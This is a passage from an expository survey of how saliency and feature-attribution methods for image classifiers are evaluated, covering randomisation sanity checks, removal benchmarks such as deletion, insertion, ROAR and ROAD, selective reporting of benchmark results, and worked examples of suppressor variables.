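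A made-up picture with two pixels, of values 1 and 0, shows the effect. Four units respond to it, with weights (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the later layers multiply their outputs by +1, −1, −1 and +1. The gradient is (0, −1), which does not resemble the picture. Without the two terms multiplied by −1, the sum is (1.5, −0.5), in which the first pixel dominates, as it does in the picture. With many more units, the error in the second pixel averages out. Zheng and colleagues prove that for one hidden layer with enough random units and no preferred direction among the weights, the map approaches the picture. In deeper networks, the partial match at each layer improves the match at the next.

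The match is looser in a trained network, where the weights are no longer random. Zheng and colleagues found that the early layers remove colour and the later layers remove much of the background, leaving the edges of the main object. Adebayo and colleagues give a simpler reason why edges appear even in plain gradient maps. In a network that slides one small filter across the picture, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the positions around it responded. These positions respond alike in an even patch of sky but differently along the outline of a bird.

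Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values can copy the picture in another way, because a pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever the network computes. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map and makes the results similar regardless of the weights.

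The LRP versions that fail do so for a related reason. They pass positive contributions backwards layer by layer. Sixt and colleagues show that repeatedly mixing values using no negative numbers brings every starting point closer to the same pattern, as repeated averaging would. After enough layers, changing the label can alter little except the map's overall strength. Among the methods they tested that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, passed.

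Zheng and colleagues show that this insensitivity has limits. When they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. So the maps do depend on the network, but random weights preserve the property that lets them reproduce the input image.

### Three replies to the original test

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of pictures can determine the test's result. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct heatmap has to highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to it for the same reason. The trained and random networks' heatmaps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has a similar problem, since its photographs often show a single centred object.

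To test this, they designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In a second task, they combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained networks looked clearly different from its maps for a random network.

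These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't show that its maps are informative for ordinary photographs, because Yona and Greenfeld built the tasks to make the trained and random networks differ, and their evidence consists of example maps. But their reply does limit what a failed test shows, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes from it that a failure applies to a particular combination of method and task, not to the method in general. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text, so researchers who make similar comparisons for language models, for example with sparse autoencoders, need results from those models.

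Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, look instead at what layer-by-layer randomisation leaves intact. The test starts at the output, so the early layers keep their trained weights until the last steps. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after the later layers are randomised.

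Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives only about a 3% chance that both groups raise the output of a randomly weighted unit and the weaker group raises it more. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. An accurate heatmap should then stay similar too, and that similarity would count against it in the original test.

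Their other objection is that the test favours noisy maps. SSIM is close to zero for two unrelated noise patterns, so a method that produced fresh random noise every time would get an almost perfect score. Plain gradient maps are partly noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps. Binder and colleagues' 2022 preprint compares methods on three networks, averaging results over 1,000 photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in the randomisation test but clearly better in a removal test. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, and removal tests also have weaknesses, so this comparison doesn't settle which methods are better. The objection about noise doesn't depend on the comparison, because it follows from the formula for SSIM.

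*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to fix the test. Its "smooth" version averages each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture before comparing it, which removes much of the noise. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

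Their "efficient" version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes. It sorts the pixel scores into bins, calculates the entropy (which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins), and reports the relative increase:

(entropy after randomisation − entropy before) ÷ entropy before

Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original order. But this measure ignores where the scores are. If every high score moved from the bird to the background, the result would still be zero, even though the heatmap had changed completely. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP also ranked slightly below random heatmaps, which should come last.

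Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, one of the two revised tests scored higher than the original. The highest scores ranged from about 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and some of the margins were tiny. The revisions are probably improvements, but they don't make the test precise enough to rank methods that score close together.

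### What still holds, and what a pass can support

The warning about visual inspection has held up best, and none of the replies disputes it. The finding that Guided Backpropagation and some forms of LRP respond weakly to a network's last layers also holds for standard image tasks, since Sixt and colleagues reproduced it with corrected code. Binder and colleagues' objections weaken this finding somewhat, because even a faithful map should keep some features when only the last layers change. The comparison between labels shows a separate problem, which is that a map that is nearly the same for "cat" and "spaniel" cannot explain why the network predicted one label rather than the other. The objections do not affect this comparison, because the network keeps all its trained weights.

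The claim that Guided Backpropagation does not respond to the model at all has not held up. It relied partly on faulty code, and Hedström and colleagues found at least some change in every method they tested. The ranking of gradient methods above Guided Backpropagation has not held up either, because it depends on the noise in the maps and the measure used. Adebayo and colleagues had called their paper a stepping stone towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

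If a method clearly fails this test, its heatmaps would have looked the same had the model learned nothing, so they cannot support a claim about what it learned. Such a claim may still be true, and researchers can test it in other ways, as they did by removing the copyright tag from the horse picture. A failing method can also be adequate for a more modest purpose. Sixt and colleagues suggest that maps of local, low-level features may suffice for locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where such features predict the disease and the whole brain is affected.

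Passing the test shows much less than failing it. The textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. A heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, and freshly generated random noise would pass because it changes every time. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the similarity scores only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between methods.

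Some papers have used a pass on this test to support broader claims. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applied the randomisation test and a removal test to its heatmaps to "verify their efficacy". It reports that the maps became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised, "passing the test". This result is evidence that the maps depend on the classifier's weights, but almost no evidence that they highlight the right parts of a picture.

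*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and LRP so that the labels compete for each pixel, and the modified methods pass where the originals had not. The change has some merit beyond passing, since it uses information about all the labels and so addresses part of Rudin's complaint. The paper claims only that the modification "possibly" improves the quality of the maps. Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method on its randomisation score may select noisier heatmaps, so it would be risky for other researchers to adjust their methods until they pass.

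*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, still lists failed sanity checks as a common problem of methods that modify the backward pass, with Guided Backpropagation as the example. This is a fair warning about claims of what a network learned, but the failures are not enough to show that plain gradients explain the network better.

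## Benchmarks that score explanations by removing inputs

A heatmap that changes when researchers scramble the network's weights may still highlight the wrong pixels. To check for this, researchers use removal tests, in which they delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes. The output should fall sharply if the model relied on those inputs. Each method gets a single score, which makes the methods easy to rank. But a network needs a value for every pixel, so researchers have to replace the deleted pixels, and the replacement values they choose can determine which method ranks highest.

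### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion, which are now among the most common removal tests. They wanted a test that did not rely on human-drawn boxes, which can penalise a correct heatmap. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their heatmap scores, from highest to lowest.
2. Run the network on the whole picture and record its probability for the predicted class.
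3. Set the next batch of pixels in the ranking to zero, run the network again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the recorded outputs are f0, f1, …, fn, after n equal steps, the area is approximately

(½·f0 + f1 + f2 + … + ½·fn) ÷ n

A small area is better, because a good ranking makes the output fall early. The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a large area is better.

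Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe a closely related score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drops in output:

[(f0 − f1) + (f0 − f2) + … + (f0 − fn)] ÷ (n + 1)

A large value is better here. Researchers can also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking should then keep the output almost unchanged for as long as possible.

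Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to evaluate their own method, RISE. RISE covers a picture with thousands of random masks, runs the network on each masked copy, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. On ResNet-50, a standard network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was 0.727, and the next best was 0.694. RISE also had the best scores on both tests with a second network. These results are good evidence that RISE predicts the effect of blanking out pixels better than the other three methods. But the deletion test favors RISE, because it sets pixels to zero and RISE builds its heatmaps by dimming pixels to zero.

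### The fill value can decide the winner

A model with two inputs shows how much the value that replaces a removed input matters. For the model f = x1 + 2·x2 and the input (1.0, 0.4), the output is 1.8. A gradient method returns the weights, 1 and 2, and ranks x2 first, while gradient × input returns 1.0 and 0.8 and ranks x1 first.

If researchers fill deleted inputs with 0, deleting x1 lowers the output by 1.0 and deleting x2 lowers it by 0.8. If they instead use each input's average over the dataset, and those averages are 0.8 for x1 and 0.0 for x2, deleting x1 lowers the output by only 0.2, while deleting x2 still lowers it by 0.8.

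| Fill values for x1 and x2 | Drop from deleting x1 | Drop from deleting x2 | Deletion area, gradient | Deletion area, gradient × input | Winner (smaller area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Gradient × input |
| 0.8 and 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.45 | Gradient |

The model, the input and both explanations are the same in the two rows. The insertion test picks the same winners when it uses the same fill values. Neither choice of fill values is wrong. Filling with zeros measures what an input contributes compared with a value of zero, and filling with averages measures what it contributes compared with a typical value. The gradient method wins partly by luck, because it doesn't use the averages. It would have lost if the averages had been 0.0 and 0.4. Wang and Wang argue that removal tests are unfair to the gradient method anyway, because such tests measure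 contributions rather than sensitivity.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of explanation methods also changes greatly with the filling in a large network. They ran the deletion test on ResNet-50 with more than 15 methods and more than 2,000 photographs, using noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages, and fillings that kept some of the picture's frequencies. They also proved that for a linear model, filling with zeros makes gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and a simple covering method optimal, while adding uniform noise makes plain gradients and SmoothGrad optimal. Researchers who know this could choose a filling that favors a particular method before running the test.

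A good filling should remove the information in a pixel without making the picture unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that existing fillings that did better on one goal did worse on the other. With most of them, the network predicted some class with high confidence even when the picture contained only filling. The researchers propose a new filling computed from the network, which improves the trade-off but does not remove it.

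Insertion rankings were much more stable across fillings, but that may not be a good reason to prefer them. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike ordinary photographs, because the test starts with almost nothing but filling. This favours methods that quickly restore something recognisable. The deletion test gets most of its score from its early steps, when the picture is still fairly normal.

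### Unnatural pictures and retraining

Even the deletion test soon gives the network pictures unlike any in its training data. The network's output may fall because an important pixel is missing or because the picture is unfamiliar, and the score does not distinguish between these causes. Wang and Wang found that deleting random pixels initially lowered a network's output faster than deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. A random ranking contains no information about the network, so the faster drop does not make it a better explanation. With the methods that scored best, including plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, the test deleted scattered pixels, as random deletion does, whereas with Grad-CAM it deleted solid patches.

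They then deleted pixels at random from the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the output faster than deleting them in Grad-CAM's order or deleting pixels at random from the whole image, which suggests that the location of the deleted pixels and how scattered they were both contributed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unnatural pictures can affect a network's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average value, the accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it. The researchers also showed with artificial data that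 removal without retraining can reward variables unrelated to the target.

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers make a heatmap for every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average value, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues tested this on three photo datasets with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks for each setting.

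Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did no better, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the gradients from noisy copies of the input before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much those gradients vary. Squaring without averaging raised the three basic methods slightly above random. They had therefore failed partly because they ranked inputs with large negative scores as the least important.

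The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020), which also uses the test, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. For example, a correct heatmap for the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag would highlight the tag. ROAR would then remove the tag from the horse pictures and train a new classifier, which could learn to recognise riders, hurdles or the horses themselves. The new classifier's accuracy might hardly fall, in which case ROAR would give a poor score to a heatmap that was right about the original classifier.

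Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but they argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may carry the same information. They expect to detect such duplication because accuracy should drop suddenly when the last copy is removed. This works in their artificial example, but the horse classifier could switch to a different kind of evidence that had not been removed. ROAR is therefore a reasonable test of claims about which pixels carry information in a dataset, but a weak test of claims about a particular network.

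### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also creates a problem, because a network can learn from the shape of the gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. Removing the pixels that a correct heatmap highlights removes the object and leaves a gap on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the correct heatmap gets a bad score.

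To see how much this matters, they trained a network on the shapes alone, with no picture content, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For one method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes it harder to see which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each pixel directly beside, above or below it and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Some neighbours may be missing too, so ROAD solves equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. With this filling, rankings were hardly different with or without retraining the network, so ROAD skips retraining. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. *Geometric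 Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD works only for images, because the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

ROAD also made the results more consistent. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed value, the ranking of methods from removing the most important pixels first was almost unrelated to the ranking from removing the least important first. One of the four variants of Integrated Gradients ranked last among them in one order and first in the other. With ROAD, the rank correlation between the two orders across eight methods rose from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining, and from −0.01 to 0.61 with it. This is a large improvement, but all eight methods were variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, and at a correlation of 0.58 a method can still do well in one order and badly in the other. Rong and colleagues point out that perfect agreement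 may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

Both tests still respond to the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two rankings that contain no information about any model, one that removes random pixels and one that removes a random rectangle. When half the pixels were removed from photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with random pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle as a much better explanation. The gap probably arises because a retrained network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but can't infer a whole missing bird. In Wang and Wang's experiment, which did not use retraining, scattered pixels scored better, so the decision to retrain can favour one kind of heatmap over another.

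Song and colleagues also blurred existing heatmaps. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. A different smoothing operation improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76. Many of the gains were small, and the comparisons overlap because they reuse the same pictures and networks. Blurring can also make a noisy ranking more accurate by averaging out errors, so a better score after blurring is sometimes deserved. The rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contain nothing that averaging could improve.

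This bias may explain part of the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad in the original ROAR experiments. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely across the image. In another case, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that its new method scored slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smoothness was responsible, so they smoothed their own heatmaps, and the difference disappeared.

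### How far the tests agree

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed methods from psychology for checking whether different tests and raters give consistent results. They scored heatmaps from four explanation methods and an edge detector, using one network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two of the scores were AOPC in each removal order, and the third was the correlation between each pixel's heatmap value and the drop from removing that pixel alone. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset average or random colours.

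One of their questions was whether a score ranks the methods in the same order for every picture. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the ranking is identical for every picture, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than chance would predict. They also checked whether different scores agreed about the same heatmaps. They concluded that the scores can be unreliable, depend on implementation details, and do not all measure the same thing. Rong and colleagues describe the agreement as "alarmingly low".

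The study covers only one small network and a few methods. Alpha may also be low because the best method really does differ from picture to picture. An average score would then still describe the methods correctly, but it would not reliably show whether the next heatmap is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues stress this difference because people who use a heatmap to make a decision usually have only one picture. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the classifier differently to make the rankings more consistent, which may improve a benchmark but does not help someone who has to explain an existing model.

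*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger comparison, LATEC, which applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods and has produced 326,000 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, give LATEC's total as 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues report a high risk that conflicting metrics lead to unreliable rankings, and warn that researchers who use one or a few metrics risk selection bias.

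LATEC's metrics cover faithfulness, robustness and complexity, so some of this conflict is expected. For example, a very simple heatmap can still be unfaithful. Disagreement is more worrying between tests of the same quality, such as deletion with two ways of filling in the removed inputs, or ROAD with two removal orders. Picard and colleagues and Rong and colleagues both found disagreement of this kind.

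The methods' ranking also depends on the model and data. According to Elangovan and Ting, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that the order of eight methods varied markedly between network designs, datasets and test settings. It proposes combining rankings from many settings into one overall ranking. This makes it harder to get a method ranked highly by choosing a favourable setting, but if most of the settings share a bias, such as one that favours smooth heatmaps, the combined ranking will have it too.

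### Benchmark-led reporting

In benchmark-led reporting, a paper presents a method's score on a standard test as the main evidence that its explanations are good. The number of available tests makes this evidence weaker than it looks. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that proposed automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the more than 400 metrics it found into 41 groups. Eighteen of these groups directly measure faithfulness. The group containing ordinary removal tests draws on 75 publications, and the group of tests that retrain models draws on ten. Because the review counted only papers that proposed a metric or a new variant, removal tests alone exist in dozens of versions.

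Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, so authors usually have to argue that their method beats others. They can choose the metric, the filling, the removal order, the dataset, the model and the rival methods. If five methods were equally good and the winner in each of ten test settings were random, any given method would have an 89% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real settings overlap, so the chance is lower in practice, but a researcher who tries several settings and publishes the best result will often have a win to report.

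A metric can favor its designers' own explanation method without anyone cheating. Dembinsky and colleagues note that researchers usually introduce a metric in the same paper as a new method, and Wang and Wang complain that many such metrics serve to show off the method. People naturally build their idea of a good explanation into both the method and its test. Neither group counts how often new methods win on their own metrics, so the size of the effect is unknown.

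A method's ranking can depend heavily on the test settings and on which other methods are included, as later results for RISE show. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE again had the best insertion score on ImageNet, at 0.50 against 0.34 for LIME and 0.28 for LRP. But in the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.044, much worse than LRP and DeepLIFT at 0.014 and Integrated Gradients at 0.029. The original 2018 comparison included none of those three methods, and its results alone would have led a reader to expect RISE to do well in both tests. The exact gaps are uncertain because the later benchmark used only 100 pictures per dataset and scores varied widely between pictures.

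*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar split and explains it. Deletion favours sharply focused heatmaps, while insertion favours more spread-out ones that bring back secondary details. The paper's own method dominated the deletion test, and RISE excelled at insertion. The authors argue that deletion is the better test because it stays closer to the original picture, and Picard and colleagues' later measurements support that argument. The paper gives both scores, so readers can judge for themselves.

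Elangovan and Ting describe how someone could deliberately exploit the choice of settings, which they call benchmark gaming. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heatmaps overlapped before and after a final stage of training. With one heatmap method, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With another method, InceptionV3 scored 0.643 and DenseNet201 scored 0.690. A developer could publish only the first comparison and call InceptionV3 the more stable network. Elangovan and Ting show that this is possible but do not identify anyone who did it.

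### Whether shared toolkits make results comparable

The best defence of benchmarks is that shared tests are better than every author inventing their own. If everyone runs the same code on the same data, researchers have to test new methods under conditions they did not design. Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, provides such code. According to *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), Quantus sorts its metrics into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic properties. *OpenXAI* (2022) goes further by combining datasets, explanation methods and metrics with public leaderboards for comparing new methods.

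Shared code in these projects prevents accidental differences between two versions of the same test, and a leaderboard with fixed settings prevents researchers from quietly choosing their own. But a toolkit with dozens of metrics makes it easier to try many of them. Elangovan and Ting count more than 35 in Quantus and say that results depend heavily on the metric and settings used. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* still describes the variety of evaluations as a significant barrier to standardisation, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on when to use which metric.

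*H-Sets* (2026) uses the ROAD code in Quantus to evaluate a new method for explaining image classifiers. It sensibly avoids deletion and insertion because they create unnatural images, and ROAR because it requires compute-heavy retraining. It tests only one removal order, with the most important pixels removed first, and cites the original ROAD paper to say that the opposite order gives the same results. That overstates the finding in the ROAD paper, where Rong and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.6 between the two orders.

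*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) also uses ROAD, on images of burn scars, but reports both removal orders and compares nine methods. Its new method came first in both orders. It scored 0.657 against 0.629 for the runner-up when the least important inputs were removed first (higher is better), and 0.114 against 0.128 when the most important were removed first (lower is better). The paper presents ROAD as a complement to other removal tests and says that it reduces the effects of unnatural inputs without eliminating them. The results are good evidence that the new method ranks inputs better than the other eight on this task and with this way of filling in removed inputs, but weaker evidence about other tasks, because the comparison uses one dataset. They also do not include a random ranking.

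Readers cannot compare the two papers' scores because *H-Sets* reports an average drop in the model's output, *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* reports areas under curves, and they use different data. The shared test has still made each paper's own comparison easier to repeat.

Some simple checks would make individual scores more informative. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary metrics, trying different reasonable settings, and comparing results with random or naive explanations. The online version of their review, from the German research centre DFKI, lists 15 publications that test whether an explanation differs significantly from such baselines. Song and colleagues advise authors to report how smooth their heatmaps are alongside ROAR scores. Comparing a new method with random rectangles and blurred versions of the rival heatmaps would show whether it scored higher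 because of the shape of the area it removes. Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the internal workings of language models, need similar baselines.

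## A two-variable problem with a known answer

Researchers use removal tests to rank explanations of large networks without knowing the correct explanation. They can avoid this difficulty by inventing a problem so small that they can calculate the best model and know in advance which inputs carry information about the target. Even then, the result of a removal test can contradict an expert's judgment of the same explanation.

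### How an uninformative variable improves predictions

A suppressor variable carries no information about the target but helps a model cancel noise in another variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. But normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading may be high for a young patient and ordinary for an old one. A model that also takes age as an input can adjust each reading for it and predict the disease better.

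Their Example A reduces this to two inputs. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

X1 = Y + N1

X2 = N2

where N1 and N2 are normally distributed noise with an average of zero. X1 corresponds to blood pressure and X2 to age. Suppose that both noises have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. X2 is independent of Y, but it gives a good idea of how much noise X1 contains, since the best estimate of N1 from X2 is 0.8 × X2. The best linear model subtracts this estimate from X1 and predicts +1 if the result is positive. Haufe and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives about 0.78 for X1 and −0.62 for X2.

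Suppose Y is +1 and both noises are −1.5. X1 is then −0.5, so a model with only X1 would wrongly predict −1. The model with both inputs adds −0.39 from X1 and +0.94 from X2, gets 0.55, and correctly predicts +1.

The same subtraction helps on average. The noise in X1 has a standard deviation of 1. After the model subtracts 0.8 × X2, the remaining noise has a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution.

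| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| X2 alone | 50% |
| X1 alone | 84.1% |
| X1 and X2 | 95.2% |
| X1 and X2, with X2 set to its average | 84.1% |
| X1 and X2, with X2 shuffled between cases | 78.3% |

### Why the removal test and the expert disagree

Setting X2 to its average in a removal test lowers the accuracy from 95.2% to 84.1%, so X2 is important by that test. An expert who knows that X2 is unrelated to the target Y would call an explanation that highlights X2 wrong. Both judgments rest on correct facts, and they differ only because "important" can mean either that the model needs a variable to predict as well as it does or that the variable is related to Y.

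Which meaning matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a hospital's software mixed up patients' ages, a model like this one would subtract the wrong amounts, and its accuracy would fall to 78.3%, worse than if it had never used age. The hospital's engineers need to know that the model depends on age, but the same explanation would only mislead a medical researcher looking for causes of the disease.

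Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use a protected attribute, such as sex, to predict how well people will work, which may be discrimination. It may also use the attribute to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs, which may correct for a bias in the data. A feature attribution can look the same in both cases, so someone checking the model for discrimination needs more than the attribution.

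The statement that a model "uses" an input can be ambiguous. In Haufe and colleagues' Example B, X1 equals Y − X2, and the best model adds the two inputs to recover Y exactly. If X2 rose by 1 in the real world, X1 would fall by 1 and the output would stay the same. If someone edited only the value of X2 that the model receives, the output would rise by 1. A claim that the model uses X2 is therefore incomplete without a statement of what happens to X1 when X2 changes.

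### Which methods give credit to suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods produce in Example A. It assumes that a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the target, so the correct score for X2 is zero. Most of the methods give X2 a nonzero score.

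| X2 gets a non-zero score | X2 gets a score of zero |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Pattern (covariance of each input with the model's output) |
| LIME | Marginal plots (average output among cases with a given input value) |
| SHAP, in two versions | FIRM (how much that average varies) |
| Integrated Gradients | PatternAttribution (LRP-like, but uses the pattern) |
| Counterfactual explanations (smallest change that alters the prediction) | Shapley values based on the model's fit to the target, in a simplified version |
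| Permutation importance (shuffles an input) | |
| Partial dependence plots (vary one input and average over the others) | |
| Pixel flipping (a removal test) | |

The methods on the right use the relationships between variables in the data. In Example A, the model's output is unrelated to X2 across real cases, because the subtraction removes exactly the part of X1 that varies with X2. Most of the methods on the left use the model's weights or change X2 while leaving X1 alone, so they find an effect of X2.

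For the case above, the usual version of SHAP gives X1 a score of −0.39 and X2 a score of +0.94. These scores describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but a doctor who saw them could easily conclude that age was evidence for the disease and blood pressure was evidence against it.

Ignoring low scores would not solve the problem. If the noise in X1 had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the weight on X2 would be 2.4 times as large as the weight on X1. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a linear problem with a perfectly uninformative suppressor, and that real suppressors will often have some relation to the target.

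Their criterion can also reject correct explanations. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) consider a target that is the product of two inputs. If each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither input alone is related to the target, but together they determine it. A method that satisfied the criterion would have to give both inputs a score of zero.

Martin and Haufe therefore look at inputs together, but they use knowledge of what causes what. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the blood glucose reading is

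85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise

Under ordinary Shapley values, eating more carbohydrates appears to make diabetes less likely. In the example's formula, a glucose reading of 130 implies a 99% chance of diabetes after 20 grams of carbohydrates but only 21% after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains more of the reading. This makes sense as a prediction but would be absurd as medical advice. The modified Shapley values give the breakfast a score of zero and attribute the prediction to the glucose reading instead. Calculating them requires knowing or estimating the causal relationships, and the method does not apply directly to image pixels, which have no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

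### What synthetic images add

Larger artificial problems show whether suppressors also affect explanations of neural networks. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated 64-by-64-pixel pictures of T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background and treated the pixels belonging to the shapes as the ground truth. A linear model could solve only one of the four tasks. Each dataset contained 40,000 pictures.

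The background was independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a shape contains some information about the noise on top of the shape and can act as a suppressor, like X2.

One study applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of model. One measure was the share of each heatmap's total score that fell on the ground-truth pixels. Smoothed backgrounds usually made the results worse, and in two of the non-linear tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector did better than nearly all the explanation methods. Models with similar accuracy also produced very different heatmaps, and no method was best in every case. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were partly designed to ignore suppressors, did well on the linear task but less well on most of the others.

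These results are good evidence that the heatmaps often fail to locate the pixels that carry information about the label. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness. If a network uses a background pixel to cancel noise, a faithful heatmap may highlight that pixel, but this benchmark would count it as an error. The edge detector's success also shows that a method can score well without using any information about the model.

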